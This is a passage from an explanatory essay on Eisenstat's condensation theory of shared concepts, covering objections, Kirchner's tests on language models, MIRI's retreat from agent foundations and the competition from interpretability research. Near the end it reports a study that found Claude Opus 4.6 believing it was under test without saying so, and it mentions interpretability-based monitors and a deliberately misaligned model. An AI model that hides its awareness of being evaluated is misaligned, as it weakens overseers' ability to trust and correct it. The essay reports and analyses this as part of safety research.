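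Both theories have trouble when evidence about a concept is spread over many observations. *Natural Latents* gives the example of 1,000 rolls of a die with unknown bias. Any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, but the error bound grows with the number of observations, so it is poor for 1,000 separate rolls. Wentworth and Lorell improve the bound by treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another. Almost perfect condensation uses groups for much the same reason, but it has to work for many latent variables at once.

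### Objections to the model of retrieval

Demski objected that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and this also limits what the objectivity theorem guarantees. Rewriting a notebook in a reversible code leaves its entropy unchanged, however long the decoding takes, so a plain notebook and an encrypted one get the same scores. The theorem can show that Bob's latent variables determine Alice's without showing that anyone could work hers out in a reasonable time. That is a serious gap for someone trying to read the concepts inside an AI system, and Demski did not propose a way to close it.

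He did consider changing the rule that a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the questions. A guest could always combine two questions into one, such as "What are the capitals of France and Germany?", so the theory's distinction between one question and several seems artificial. Demski suggested letting the notebook with all the tags contain instructions for deciding what else to fetch. But then the arrangement that minimizes retrieval would compress every answer separately and fetch only the one needed, so nothing would be shared. Minimizing storage as well as retrieval would restore a reason to share, and Demski thought this trade-off might lead to a different theory of abstraction.

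A more technical problem affects the version of the theory based on computer programs. This version measures the length of the strings needed to produce a particular set of data, so it does not need a probability distribution. It works well on a picture of two red squares, for example. One string can describe a red square in general, two more can describe the individual squares, and a top string can specify how to combine them. Producing all the pixels of one square takes three of these strings, which is close to the best possible, but producing a single pixel takes the same three.

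*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* illustrates the difficulty with small pieces of information using a random sequence in which 70% of the digits are ones and the rest are zeros. Each digit contains 0.88 bits of information on average, but a string cannot be shorter than 1 bit. Giving every digit its own string therefore makes no use of the fact that ones are more common, while combining digits means reading a longer string to look up just one. The notes attribute a possible solution, perhaps unfinished, to Eisenstat. The top string would assign a probability p to each of the others, which would then count as log₂(1/p) bits, whatever its length. A one would count as 0.51 bits and a zero as 1.74, which gives the correct average of 0.88.

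### Tests on language models

Eisenstat's paper describes what a good condensation looks like but gives no procedure for finding one. So in *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner scored candidate concepts taken from existing methods. He turned each feature of a network's activity into a yes-or-no variable and used the word positions it correlated with as its contribution set.

Kirchner began with artificial data for which he knew the true concepts. Each example had eight items and seven hidden yes-or-no concepts: one affecting all eight items, two each affecting half of them, and four each affecting a neighbouring pair. Each concept was present 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the improvement that the true concepts would have given, and it scored best when he set its features to be active 15% of the time. Principal component analysis and a control that used random directions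 did much worse.

The sparse autoencoder led on the children's stories in both a small model and GPT-2 small, and the random control came last each time. The score can also explain why principal component analysis did better on the repeated-word task. Identifying one of 50 words takes 5.6 bits. Four features that each pick out a single word provide about 0.6 bits in total, while four that each cover a fifth of the words can provide up to 2.9. When Kirchner reduced the list to eight words, the advantage of principal component analysis shrank, as this explanation predicts.

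These experiments tested the score, not the objectivity theorem. They covered only short passages because the number of possible contribution sets doubles with each added word, so a 50-word passage has more than a thousand trillion. On random 12-token passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately. Kirchner did not conclude that ordinary text lacks shared concepts. He had chosen word positions as the given variables, and the fifth word of one random passage is mostly unrelated to the fifth word of another. He suggested that grammatical units such as phrases and clauses might work better.

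## The dispute over whether foundational research can help in time

Even people who think research like Eisenstat's is worthwhile in principle disagree about whether it can produce anything useful before AI systems become dangerous. Some of them, including the leaders of the institute that hired him, doubt that it can.

### MIRI's change of strategy

Early in 2024, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. Harlan Stewart, who runs its newsletter, explained that the institute had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt work on the most advanced AI for a very long time.

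That June, MIRI announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and backed the team, but AI had advanced so quickly that they now doubted such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered refocusing the team or making it an independent group with its own funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

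The announcement doesn't mention Eisenstat. MIRI's *Team* page listed him under "Research" in May 2026, almost two years later, but it is unclear whether he had stayed throughout or left and come back. His listing also doesn't mean that MIRI's leaders had regained confidence in agent foundations. A MIRI employee said in 2024 that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

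One reader found the decision odd, given the new strategy. The reader argued that the benefit of a pause in AI development is the extra time, so an organisation that calls for one should want to fund research on the problems people would need to solve during it. Another reader thought the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment, which would make a delay with no progress worthless.

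MIRI's leaders could answer that a halt has to come first, because research done now will be wasted without one. That is a reason for MIRI to spend its money elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the research is useless. If governments stopped AI development for decades, slow theoretical work would be one of the better uses of the time. Anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years and no halt needs a different reason to do this research.

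In 2024 a supporter of the team drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the researchers, so that their work would be ready if AI systems became able to help with it. The supporter never published the letter, because they decided the team would be better off with its own institution. The letter's argument has become stronger since then. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so if a researcher can state a question precisely, answering it may no longer take years.

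Some of Eisenstat's open questions are close to that point. An AI system might quickly check the theorems about almost perfect condensations that he described without proofs. It is harder to see how proving theorems would help him decide which definition to use for pictures. AI systems may eventually help choose definitions too, but the same abilities would also help companies build more powerful AI, so Eisenstat might work much faster and still not gain any time relative to them.

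Demski lost his job when the team left, but decided to continue working on agent foundations. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him that this would be better than switching. He wrote that summer that the bottleneck in AI safety was still confusion about the relevant concepts, such as human values. If he is right, a short deadline is no reason to drop conceptual work, because other research will stall without it. But a researcher who thinks that current methods can make AI safe enough has no reason to accept that confusion is the bottleneck.

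Very few people do this work. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* page, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on theories of shared concepts. It lists Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell and Paul Colognese. Agent foundations as a whole is somewhat larger. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series, with about 35 places. Several former MIRI researchers tried to raise money through a shared organisation but received relatively little. With so few people, progress is likely to be slow, although the field also takes very few resources from the rest of alignment research.

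### Whether the mathematics would apply to real systems

Doubts about relevance go back to at least 2017, when Daniel Dewey, then at Open Philanthropy, questioned whether MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design", as the institute called much of this work, would apply to the advanced AI systems that people would build. He thought it more promising to have systems learn from humans how to reason. In his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*, Richard Ngo questioned the assumption that intelligence has a simple and powerful theory. He contrasted momentum, which has such a theory in physics, with evolutionary fitness, which depends on countless details of an organism and its surroundings.

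*Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) is the best-known defence of the field. It begins with a simple plan for alignment, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and train an AI to pursue the good ones. People will sometimes label bad outcomes as good, and the AI may learn a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere. Neither problem looks serious until a powerful system optimises hard for the goal it has learned. Wentworth compares this to a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it.

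Some definitions do survive such pressure. Wentworth imagines engineers who want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. Making sure that the radio signal is uncorrelated with the internal one isn't enough. Suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio signal is its square. Their correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that the internal signal was 0. If the engineers instead make sure that the two signals have no mutual information, the radio signal reveals nothing about the internal one, however clever the eavesdropper is.

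Wentworth calls a definition of this quality a "True Name", and thinks alignment needs them for ideas such as goals, optimisation and abstraction. He concedes that people sometimes succeed without them. Markets produced good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of them, and people used the one-time pad, an unbreakable code, before anyone could prove it was secure. But people also got markets and codes wrong many times, often disastrously, and with a powerful AI they may not notice a mistake until it is too late to correct.

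Eisenstat has not publicly made this argument, but his theory is the kind Wentworth is asking for, and it uses the same mathematics of information. Wentworth also proposes testing a definition by showing, mathematically and by experiment, that whatever fits it has the other properties people expect of the concept. People expect different minds to be able to share concepts, and Eisenstat has proved that good condensations have this property, but the experimental work has barely begun.

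Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, argues that his own research doesn't need experiments. He wants to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet, and he expects them to be deadly by default, so he can't safely build one to study. He thinks current AI models don't show the behaviour he is interested in. He also thinks he lacks an understanding of facts he already has. He models his approach on the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out largely by thinking, and he points out that people deliberately invented general-purpose programming languages before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

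A long anonymous comment under the post disputes nearly all of this. The commenter argues that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that never did, and that computation may be unusually easy to describe mathematically. The commenter also argues that humans and current language models are both agents to some degree, so if a theory explains nothing about either, there is little reason to trust its claims about a superintelligence. Another reader answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that information theory and relativity both began with somebody thinking. The commenter replied that scientists refined such ideas by checking them against experiments.

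Altair's defence would not help Eisenstat much, and he doesn't need it. Altair accepts that interpretability researchers can usefully experiment on existing models. Eisenstat wants to explain why existing networks and people share concepts, so his theory should apply to them. Kirchner's proposed comparison of two sparse autoencoders is the kind of experiment the critic wants. It could not disprove the objectivity theorem, but it could show that the features researchers extract from real networks are too far from good condensations for the theorem to be much use.

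A June 2026 post, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, looks for a way to settle the question of relevance in principle. Its author, who writes as Fernand0, complains that none of the field's progress makes anyone feel closer to its goal, but also that nobody has shown the goal to be impossible. Immanuel Kant argued that there are only three ways to define God, and that none of them contains enough to prove that God exists. Fernand0 suggests trying the same with agency, by listing every level of abstraction at which it could be defined and then showing that each definition contains too little to support the theorems that alignment needs. Fernand0 has not done this, and has marked the post as incoherent and under major revision.

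The post compares agency with computation, which has definitions at several levels of abstraction. The most abstract definition ignores how fast computers run and what they are made of, but it is still enough to prove that Turing machines and the lambda calculus, two very different models of computing, can compute exactly the same things. More concrete definitions add running time, then the limits of our universe, then actual chips.

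Eisenstat's theorem is a result of the same type. He defines a good condensation without reference to any particular mind or machine, and this definition is enough to prove that different ways of organising the same information must roughly agree. The abstract notion of a concept therefore isn't empty, at least as he defines it. The result is weaker than the one about computation, because some sets of given variables have no perfect condensation, while anything a Turing machine can compute has an equivalent in the lambda calculus. The theorem also covers only concepts, not goals or actions, so a refutation of theories of agency might not affect it.

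Fernand0 has also argued that it makes no sense to ask for more "empirical grounding" in agent foundations. In this view, if the subject is coherent, it will end up as a self-contained body of proofs, like the theory of computation, and if it isn't, experiments won't help. Finding out which results are worth pursuing is useful, but it happens outside the field. That may be a reasonable boundary, but it makes little difference to whether Eisenstat's research is useful for alignment. His proofs don't depend on data, but finding out whether trained networks come close to meeting the theorem's conditions does.

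A reader of Demski's review, *Condensation*, objected to the use of information theory. The reader expected almost everything of value to consist eventually of abstract computation, and thought information theory, like medicine, might matter only in the present phase of human life. Someone else replied that such computations might resemble the physical world and raise the same problems. Even if the objection is right about the distant future, it gives little reason to avoid information theory when studying the networks people are building now.

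### Whether empirical interpretability is enough

Demski suggested two uses for condensation. One of them, finding meaningful features in a trained network, faces stronger competition than the other, because AI companies are already trying to interpret their models' internal workings without a theory of concepts.

For years, the interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not consider them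 reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey adds that the work has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

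*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one method of translation, which uses two copies of a language model. One copy takes a snapshot of the original model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The other tries to reproduce the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together, rewarding them for an accurate reconstruction. When they used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better when they had access to these descriptions.

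This is a serious challenge to the case for Eisenstat's research. Anthropic learned something useful about what a model was thinking without a general account of what concepts are. No one has yet used Eisenstat's theory to learn anything comparable about a deployed system.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, however, that their training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful. In principle, the two copies could give ordinary words private meanings and still reconstruct the numbers perfectly. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods, and found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Such checks are easiest when people have some idea of what the model might be thinking, and would be harder for a system whose concepts no human has. A theory of when two minds' concepts must match could indicate where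 translation into human language is likely to fail. Eisenstat's theorem is a start on such a theory, but it cannot yet do this for a real network.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the prospects for understanding networks in full are much better than most researchers believe. He had helped to popularise the view that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons when they run out of room, which is a large part of the reason for using sparse autoencoders. He now thinks he misread the early evidence. In a preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

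If Cammarata is right, researchers may not need condensation to find features, because they could read most of them directly from the neurons. His findings might still interest Eisenstat. When Cammarata trained image networks of different sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broad concepts, such as one that covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Condensation can describe a general concept together with the narrower ones it includes, so it might help explain how a small network's concepts relate to a large one's. Studying that question doesn't require untangling features, but it does require some account of what it means for two sets of concepts to correspond.

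Demski's other suggestion, designing new models around condensation, has less competition from these methods because they all start with an already trained network. It is also a bigger task, since designers would need a practical way to find good condensations and models that can compute quickly with them.

The answer did not satisfy the reader who had raised the standard worries about interpretability under Demski's review. The reader asked how strong the theorem's evidence for common structures was, and whether it suggested a way forward or only offered "abstract hope". In the reader's experience, proposed mathematical frameworks are too general to make progress with. Even their broadest theorems depend on questionable assumptions, which makes the theorems hard to interpret, and the frameworks leave out something vital, such as the resources that computation requires. The reader admitted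 to being bad at mathematics and thought it might be unreasonable to expect better. Demski does not appear to have replied.

Some of this is unfair to Eisenstat, who did make progress from general definitions and stated the theorem's conditions explicitly. The complaint about computation is fair, as Demski had already acknowledged in the review. The worry about what the theorem means in practice is also fair, because Kirchner's experiments did not measure the error terms in the theorem's bound for any network.
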